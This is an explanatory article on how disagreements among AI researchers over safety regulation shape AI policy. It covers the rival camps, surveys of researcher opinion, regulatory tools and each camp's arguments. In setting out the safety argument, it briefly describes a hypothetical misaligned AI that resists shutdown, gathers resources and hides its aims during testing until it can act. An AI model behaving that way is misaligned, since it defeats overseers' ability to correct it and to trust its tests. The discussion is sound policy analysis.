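# How divisions among AI researchers over safety regulation shape AI policy

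## Who are the camps, and what are they fighting over?

AI researchers disagree publicly, and often bitterly, about whether governments should impose binding safety rules on the companies that build frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the computing power or money used to train them. Some researchers think such models could cause a catastrophe and want the law to make developers guard against it. Others think a catastrophe is unlikely, or fear the rules more than the danger, or think the argument distracts from harm that AI already does.

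The dispute matters outside universities because legislators who sponsor a safety bill cite the scientists who support it, and companies that oppose the bill also cite scientists.

### The people

The term "AI researcher" usually covers academics, technical staff at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and independent researchers, many of them at non-profit institutes. It requires no licence or degree. Only a small part of these researchers' published work concerns the dispute. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 6,442, about 6%, dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. The count omits preprints and company reports, where much safety work first appears, so the true share may be higher. Still, most of the field works on other topics,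 whatever opinions its members hold about the dispute.

The AI research community partly overlaps with business and campaigning. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, gives several examples. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now warns the public about superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky founded Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, and now works at Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set up Leading the Future with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. This super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on American elections, campaigns against candidates who want AI regulation.

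The camps also mix at lower levels. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic held between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, where a researcher from a software company argued with a man who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI. A legislator who hears from "AI researchers" may therefore be hearing from an employee, a shareholder, a grant recipient or an activist, and sometimes one person is several of these.

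### Four camps

The safety camp holds that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, chiefly because people may lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and it wants binding rules on developers. Its best-known members are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped to found modern AI, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The camp typically calls for a law requiring frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and show the results to an outsider. MIRI goes much further, proposing an international agreement to stop the advance of AI and gather AI chips into monitored facilities. *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece in The Dossier, calls this plan tyranny.

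Accelerationists believe that faster AI development does more good than harm and that safety rules mostly obstruct it. Many call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains that the name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has put much of its money into preventing AI catastrophe. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes Guillaume Verdon, founder of the start-up Extropic, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero". The camp includes Andreessen and David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI. Sacks also argues that rules would let China take the lead in AI. Accelerationists typically oppose requiring an agency's approval before a model is released. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic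 Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan profile, quotes Sacks calling one proposal for such approval a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences.

The open-model camp's first concern is open weights, the publication of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The camp asks that safety laws not restrict this. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that "capture and centralized control" is the biggest danger AI poses. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has the same stake in openness, as Jensen Huang had as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) records that Huang published an industry letter in July 2026, amid talk in Washington of a ban on open models.

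The ethics camp puts present harms first: biased hiring and policing software, surveillance, badly paid data work, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Its leading figures include Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over her paper on the flaws of large language models; Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League; and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence. Members want laws that cover systems already in use. In 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay that largely sides with this camp, called for mandatory transparency during development and legal standards for what AI systems do.

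### Where the labels fail

Several of these names began as insults or turned into them. "Doomer" is a term of derision for anyone who takes the risk of human extinction seriously, and in September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". People also apply the insults inconsistently. Vox places Anthropic on the cautious side of the industry and OpenAI, Meta and Google closer to the accelerationists, while The Dossier considers Anthropic the most doom-minded company of all. Yet on 18 November 2026 some of the most prominent people in the safety camp signed a declaration that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

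That declaration, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, drew signatories from all four camps, including Soares, Chowdhury, Wolf, Verdon and Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls them a "rare coalition". Their agreement is narrow, though, because the statement only accuses one company, Anthropic, of trading on a reputation for safety while racing to build AI that improves itself, and proposes no rules.

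Some people fit two camps, and others fit none. Sacks is an accelerationist, but Today Headline's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* reports that he also praises open models as a check on monopoly. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* fits neither the accelerationist nor the doomer camp. It rejects talk of extinction probabilities and of machines with motives, but accepts that criminals and governments can do great damage with AI and that the state must prepare for it. WVIA's guide describes a group, called "AI as a normal technology", that dismisses both utopian and apocalyptic stories.

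The safety camp is divided. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Tegmark's view that the community has increasingly split in two, with one side content to race to superintelligence "safely". People don't divide along party lines either. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, appeared at a conference in September 2026 with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to call for restrictions on AI. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren were on the same side of an AI bill.

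Writers disagree about how far apart the camps are. The Truthdig article, by a collaborator of Gebru's, places accelerationists and effective altruists very close together, since both expect AI to remake the cosmos, and places the ethics camp far from them. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström instead traces the conflict between ethics and safety mostly to misunderstandings and thinks the two camps should join forces against the accelerationists. The people describing these divisions have positions of their own, and Justen discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving.

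### What a map of camps hides

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes the fullest case against such maps. It examines the best-known division, between ethics and safety, and argues that even the vocabulary is misleading. If "safety" refers only to extinction, biased software used by police doesn't count as a safety issue, even for the people it affects. Discrimination is called "near-term" although it will last for decades, and a loss of control is called "long-term" although it might come within ten years.

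Safety researchers and ethics researchers disagree most deeply about how likely uncontrollable AI agents are. Safety researchers think such agents will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible or nonexistent in the foreseeable future. Their values differ too. Safety researchers tend to consider the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. But both groups distrust the AI companies, want regulation, and support many of the same proposals. Many people also hold a mix of views that fits neither stereotype.

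In *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, presented at the AI ethics conference AIES, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas extend the lesson to the dispute between accelerationists and the cautious. They also warn of sorting, in which people adopt a side's whole package of opinions. Sorting removes "surprising validators", the members of one side who openly say the other side has a point. Their evidence comes mostly from press articles, blogs and social media posts, so it documents the argument well but doesn't show how many researchers hold each view.

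Roytburg and Miller classified authors as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with about half expected from random pairing. They also found that 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed. These findings are compatible because the 83.1% figure doesn't show the mixed group. Safety authors collaborated within their own community in 73.5% of cases and ethics authors in 68.2%, and these rates combine to 83.1% only if every author counted is treated as either safety or ethics. The separation is therefore real among authors who fit one community, but about half of those with two or more papers have published on both sides.

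*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of 3,550 papers. Ethics papers focused more on injustice and tangible harm, and safety papers more on risks from future capabilities. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. The study could not identify people who belong to both communities, because it assigned each paper to a side beforehand, based on the conference or institution it came from. Neither study has a category for accelerationists or defenders of open weights.

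A map of camps sorts people by their reasons. A bill asks them something narrower, whether they accept a particular rule.

### What a safety law can require

Proposals for AI safety laws draw on a fairly small stock of tools. From the lightest to the heaviest they run roughly as follows.

| Tool | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Published safety plan | The developer states publicly how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. |
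| Incident reports | The developer tells an agency, within a set time, when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm. |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers may not punish staff who report dangers. |
| Outside audit | Someone independent of the developer checks whether it keeps to its plan, or tests the model directly. |
| Liability | The developer pays for damage that its model does. |
| Shutdown powers | The developer must be able to switch a model off, or the government may order it to. |
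| Licensing | Nobody may train or release certain models without a permit. |
| Halt | Nobody may train such models at all, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. |

The first four measures produce information and leave the decision to release a model with the developer. Liability also leaves that decision with the developer but makes it pay for mistakes, and how much it can expect to pay depends on the form of liability. A negligence rule requires the victim to show that the developer was careless, while strict liability makes the developer pay however careful it was. The common law has long applied strict liability to keepers of dangerous animals, and one guest at the San Francisco picnic compared AI companies to them. Shutdown powers, licensing and a halt allow the state to stop a model. The order is only approximate, since unlimited strict liability may burden a company more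 than a licence that is easy to get.

Any of these tools can also exist without legal force. TVW reports that the Trump administration chose a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. This screening resembles the examination stage of a licensing system.

People in the same camp can favor different rungs of the ladder. Different guests at the same picnic wanted better cybersecurity, heavy regulation with liability, and a complete stop to advanced AI. A defender of open weights may willingly accept safety plans and incident reports but be unable to obey a shutdown rule, because nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded.

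A law must also define whom it covers, and for frontier models it usually does so with a compute threshold, such as 10^26 training operations, above which the law applies. Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the model's parameters (its adjustable values) and by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, just under that threshold. Developers can do this calculation before training starts, and the threshold spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford runs of that size. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger, so the law misses smaller models that better methods have made just as capable. A compute threshold also implicitly settles part of the argument between the camps. Software that screens job applications needs far fewer than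 10^26 operations, so a law with such a threshold does little for the ethics camp's main concerns.

Another dispute in the United States is whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Broad preemption would displace every state AI safety law regardless of what Congress replaced them with, and would amount to deregulation if Congress replaced them with little. Floor preemption displaces state laws weaker than the federal standard but leaves stronger ones in force. President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot by itself displace state law as an act of Congress can.

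The camps formed, and in some cases came apart, around these episodes:

- March and May 2023: open letters on a pause in AI training and on the risk of extinction
- December 2023 to August 2024: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and its entry into force
- February to September 2024: California's SB 1047
- 2025: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act
- 2025 and 2026: the attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws
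- September 2026: the calls from heads of AI companies for slower development
- November 2026: the American midterm elections

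## What do AI researchers as a whole think about risk and regulation?

The people who speak for the camps are a small, self-selected part of the field. Their less prominent colleagues express calmer views in surveys. Most respondents think the chance of an AI catastrophe is small but not negligible, and a large majority want more safety research. A smaller majority of experts in the United States worry more about weak regulation than excessive regulation.

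Public debate often conflates three questions that a researcher can answer independently: how likely a catastrophe is, whether safety research deserves priority, and whether governments should regulate. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% may expect legislators to make matters worse, while one who thinks there is no chance of disaster may still want strict laws on biased hiring software.

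### Who answered

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its latest survey, which it ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. As in 2023, AI Impacts invited every recent author it could reach from five leading AI conferences and one journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives totals of 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, some of which AI Impacts dropped because they came from people it had invited by mistake.

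*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with the general public for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. A 2025 University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues received responses from more than 4,000 AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a much smaller survey to find out which beliefs underlie the disagreement. The most recent poll in the table is by the publication Cybernews, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes its method.

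| Survey | Who answered | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors, 15% of those invited | Probability that AI causes human extinction or something similar |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors, from a 10% response | The same |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | Over 4,000 researchers, a 4% response | Main concern about AI, in the respondent's own words |
| McClain and colleagues, August to October 2024 | 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 conferences, all living in the US | Whether the US government will regulate AI too little or too much |
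| Field, 2025 | 111 experts, about 10% of those emailed | Agreement with nine statements about AI risk |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers or preprints | Timing, risks and preferred pace of advanced AI |

### How likely is a catastrophe?

AI Impacts asks respondents for the probability that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% in December 2024, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of the question. Portfolio reports that across all three, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more and 26% gave 25% or more.

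The question behind this result covers both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, and the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to each. Campaigners sometimes mention only extinction. On TVW, for example, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

Few researchers in the 2023 wave held views like those of the best-known spokesmen. In that wave, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet according to AI Impacts, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is far from both Verdon's "zero or near zero" and the near-certainty of doom that some in the safety camp express.

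Most AI researchers' main concern is something other than extinction. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which developments of the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, 83% of respondents chose false information such as deepfakes and 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% chose each of authoritarian regimes controlling their populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Powerful AI with badly set goals, the safety camp's central fear, was chosen by 46%. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. As Portfolio points out, this result is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, although people cite it as a rebuttal. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still name deepfakes as their main concern.

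Two smaller polls from the autumn of 2026 had similar results. In the Cybernews poll, more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, while nearly half expected AI to do humanity good on the whole, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60 to 80%, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group declined to estimate it because too little is known. A questionnaire that asks for a percentage can easily hide this third group, since most people will give a number when asked.

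### Tools or agents

Field's survey helps explain why researchers with similar training reach such different estimates. He asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers tended to cluster into two outlooks. Researchers who see "AI as a controllable tool" think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who see "AI as an uncontrollable agent" think that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

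These are tendencies, and many respondents held a mix of these views. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Asked when humanity should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, 23% chose as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never.

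Field also tested how well his respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. For "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the share was 58%. For "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, it was 63%. Only 21% knew this last idea well or fairly well. (Field's abstract describes them as the only ones who had heard of it, which his own table contradicts.)

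The least concerned respondents tended to know these terms least, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. The strongest correlation, between knowing about instrumental convergence and doubting that people can always switch AI off, was 0.30 in size, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. People who already fear AI may also know the terms because they have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the ten or so safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and they knew the terms and worried more than the other respondents.

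Field also ran an experiment relevant to his explanation. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story, and measured opinions before and after. Opinions changed too little to count as an effect. One short text is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, opinions would probably have changed somewhat.

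### Does safety research deserve priority?

The camps barely disagree about the value of AI safety research. In the December 2024 wave of AI Impacts' survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more of it, and support was also broad in the 2023 wave. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and industry respondents rejected the idea more firmly than academics did.

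More research is easy to support because it prohibits nothing and requires little of respondents, and computer scientists may even hope to receive some of the money. So a legislator who cites the 72% as support for a licensing law is using an answer to a question about research.

### Should governments regulate?

In Pew's survey, 56% of experts worried more about the US government not going far enough in regulating AI than about it going too far. About six in ten members of the general public said the same. Another 21% of experts were unsure, so at most 23% worried more about it going too far.

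In the survey's chapter on regulation, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), McClain and colleagues report that 53% of the same experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. University experts were more likely to distrust the companies than those in private business (60% versus 39%), but the two groups' views of the government did not differ much. Experts who want regulation may well oppose a particular bill because they distrust the regulator.

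*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviews earlier surveys and concludes that AI experts broadly favour both regulation and safety measures. But agreement shrinks as the proposals become more specific. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a survey of about 264 AI researchers on the special case of AI systems that have experiences of their own. About 78% disagreed that governments should do nothing, now or ever, and about 66% disagreed with a ban. On whether governments should pass regulation now, 41% agreed and 40% disagreed. Campaigners could therefore cite the same survey to claim that most researchers favour state action, that most oppose it, or that they are evenly split.

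Researchers are also divided over how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share wanting a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, while a quarter preferred to keep the current pace. This may reflect a shift towards caution, but the two polls asked different questions of different people, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about nine points. Cybernews also polled within weeks of Anthropic's chief executive calling for slower development.

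### What the samples and the wording do to the numbers

All the published response rates are low, so the views of most AI researchers remain unmeasured. About 760 respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which is under 4% of the people invited. Those who didn't respond may hold similar views to those who did, or they may have ignored the survey because the topic bores or annoys them.

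AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this objection in detail for the 2023 wave. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid participants, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote, gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This makes it unlikely that committed safety researchers produced the headline figure, though it can't show what people who never opened the survey believe. AI Impacts is defending its own work and acknowledges affiliations with the safety community. It is more critical of O'Donovan and colleagues, contrasting their 4% response rate with its own 15% and calling their method of choosing invitees opaque.

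Survey results depend as much on who is invited as on who replies. Pew drew its "AI experts" from 21 conferences, including ones on policy, social science and ethics, so they are a broader group than the authors AI Impacts approached. Most samples include few people who build frontier models. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents them because their employers publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Even in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, only nine worked at a frontier AI company.

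Journalists and campaigners fill that gap with interviews. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and published twelve of the conversations in 2026. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it found people through its contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Such interviews are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but not of how common those beliefs are.

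The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts by decades. In the 2024 wave, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations could be automated, the answer was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If forecasts depend that much on phrasing, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of extinction risk deserves little weight.

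Expertise in AI also differs from skill in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (spring 2026) compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. The median specialist expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Surveys of researchers are most useful as evidence of what researchers believe.

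### LeCun's majority

During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that was vetoed in September 2024, Yann LeCun claimed that the overwhelming majority of AI scientists opposed it. To support this, he would have needed a poll of a defined population, such as recent authors at the main conferences, with a sample that neither side had recruited. The poll would have had to describe the bill's duties neutrally and include a "don't know" option. Its date would also have mattered, because the legislature amended the bill before passing it.

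No poll appears to have asked AI researchers about the bill. The AI Impacts, Pew and Field surveys asked about general attitudes, not named bills. Pew's was the closest in time, running from 14 August to 31 October 2024, which included the last weeks before the veto. Its result makes it unlikely that most experts opposed regulation in general. But Pew asked about the federal government, and a researcher who wanted federal rules could still have opposed any state law, or opposed this one because of its implications for open weights. LeCun's claim is therefore unsupported, though not refuted. The bill's supporters also had no data showing that most researchers agreed with them.

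Such polls are lacking because a bill can move faster than a survey. SB 1047 went from introduction to veto in less than eight months, while AI Impacts took 21 months just to get from fieldwork to publication. Legislators had only signatures in time, and these are weak evidence of what most researchers think. A majority of the authors on AI Impacts' mailing list would be nearly 10,000 people, so a letter with 1,000 signatures would represent about 5% of the list even if every signatory were on it.

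## What does each camp argue, and why does evidence not settle it?

Each camp's case is coherent but depends on at least one premise that nobody can yet test. Researchers can measure what a model does today, but not how it would behave if it were far more capable than its makers, or what a law passed now will have cost by 2040. In 2023, people who disagreed about AI risk spent two months examining one another's arguments, and their estimates of the risk barely changed.

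### The safety argument

Häggström, a mathematician who says his own work lies mostly on the safety side, sets out the case that AI could destroy humanity. With the step from danger to law added, it runs:

1. People can build machines vastly better than humans at the mental skills that taking over the world would require.
2. They may do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless developers align such a machine's goals with human values, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense.
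4. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and competing companies won't wait until somebody does.
5. Therefore the law should make developers guard against catastrophe.

The claim that such machines are possible has the firmest support. Häggström argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, and that it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible mind. The claim about goals rests on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a machine won't become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. Instrumental convergence implies that the machine would gather resources, resist being switched off and hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. If it hid its aims, good behaviour in tests would prove little.

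Bengio's (2024) central point in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* is that there is no known method of control. He also answers the objection that company self-regulation and existing laws will suffice. Without that answer, his argument would show that there is a danger but not that new laws are needed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may become very capable but deny that capability turns quickly into power. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and people can limit what an AI system does through audits, monitoring and restricted access. They would rather make society resilient and collect evidence about real failures than build policy around superintelligence. Their reply is weaker in the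 case of a company that hands control of its research to AI, because that company need not wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

### The accelerationist argument

Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* is the best-known statement of the opposite case:

1. Intelligence has produced most of the improvements in human life, and AI will add to it in every field, so delay costs lives and wealth.
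2. AI is software that people build, own and control. It has no drive to survive and no reason to kill anyone.
3. Nobody can test predictions of extinction, so they can't justify restricting a useful technology.
4. Existing law already covers most crimes that people might commit with AI, and defenders can use AI too.
5. Therefore governments should let companies build AI as fast as they can.

The strongest argument in this case is that delay does harm, and safety advocates sometimes don't address it. If a drug that AI helped to design would save 100,000 people a year, a rule that delayed it by six months would lead to 50,000 deaths, and no one could identify which people the drug would have saved.

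The claim about control is much weaker. A modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and developers discover much of it afterwards. A system could also resist shutdown without a survival instinct, if staying on helps it finish its task. Andreessen's demand for testable predictions is reasonable, but his own forecast of AI's benefits isn't testable either. The size of the delay also depends on the rule. A company can publish a safety plan without postponing a release, while a licensing agency could hold one up for months.

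### Competition with China

In his essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk, and David Sacks argues along similar lines. On this view, the country that leads in AI will gain military and political power over others, and China's government would use that power to spread authoritarian control. American safety rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so a law meant to prevent a catastrophe would make Chinese dominance more likely.

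Bengio answers several objections, including geopolitical pressure and the claim that treaties are impractical. The safety camp's main reply is that if nobody can control a superhuman system, the country that builds it first gains nothing. A lead is also worth little if spies can copy the model, so a law that makes companies secure their models could both improve safety and protect a country's lead. China also regulates its developers. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments for many public generative AI services, although those rules deal largely with content.

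The argument is strong against a halt by one country alone, which is why MIRI wants an international agreement, but weak against a duty to report incidents, because writing reports takes little effort away from development. Its strength against licensing falls somewhere in between and depends on how long a licence takes and how large the American lead is.

### The ethics argument

The ethics camp begins with harm that its members have measured. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The camp's wider case is roughly this:

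1. AI systems already harm people, often those who are worst off.
2. The harm follows from decisions by identifiable companies, so the law can reach it.
3. Stories about superhuman machines exaggerate what AI can do, which helps the companies selling it.
4. Legislators have limited time, and speculative dangers take it away from real ones.
5. Therefore the law should deal with present systems first.

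The journalist Garrison Lovely describes the charges of hype and distraction as common in the camp. In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Émile Torres add that engineers can test a product with a defined purpose, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. This engineering argument supports strict rules on frontier models without any appeal to superintelligence.

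The best reply is to the charge that worrying about future AI distracts people from present harms. Häggström points out that attention may not be fixed. If fear of future AI makes people care more about AI in general, some of that interest will reach present harms too. He cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in the months after extinction risk became front-page news. In an experiment the same year, Friedrich found that people who had first read about safety concerns were more supportive of tackling ethics problems. The evidence so far goes against the charge, but Häggström doesn't treat either result as conclusive, and Grunewald's figures can't isolate a cause because so much else happened to AI in 2023.

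It doesn't address whether the extinction risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, calls that risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström complains that ethicists rarely explain where the safety argument goes wrong. He is a partisan in this dispute, and a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor gives the kind of explanation he asked for.

### The premises that carry the dispute

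These arguments depend mostly on disagreements about how soon dangerous AI could arrive, how controllable it would be, who bears the burden of proof, and whether legislators can correct early rules later.

The camps disagree about timing. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Bengio, relies on the view of many experts that superhuman capabilities could arise within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a timescale of decades. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, legislators lose little by waiting for better evidence, but on Bengio's timescale that evidence may arrive too late to use.

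In the dispute over control, each side can fit the same observation into its own theory. If a model behaves well in tests, it may be safe or it may be concealing something, while misbehavior may show that the danger is real, or that testing works and people catch problems in time.

No experiment can settle who should bear the burden of proof, because the answer depends on which mistake a person would rather make. The safety camp wants developers to show that a model is safe before release, as drug companies must do for a new drug. Accelerationists want the people who would restrict a technology to prove harm first. The ethics camp also puts the burden on companies, but for the hiring or policing software they already sell.

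Accelerationists also fear that bad rules will last. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from 2023, blames precaution for blocking nuclear power, a mistake with decades of consequences. Safety advocates answer that a legislature can repeal a law but can't reverse an extinction. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the underlying problem. While a technology is young, governments can easily change its course but don't know what to change, and by the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is hard. An expiry date in a law eases the accelerationists' worry, though it doesn't help a company that has already left the market.

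### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with sharply different views of AI risk to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the method as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

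The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on hour-long video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or world output was below $1 trillion a year.

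| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
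| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI risk that spring. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments mostly accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either.

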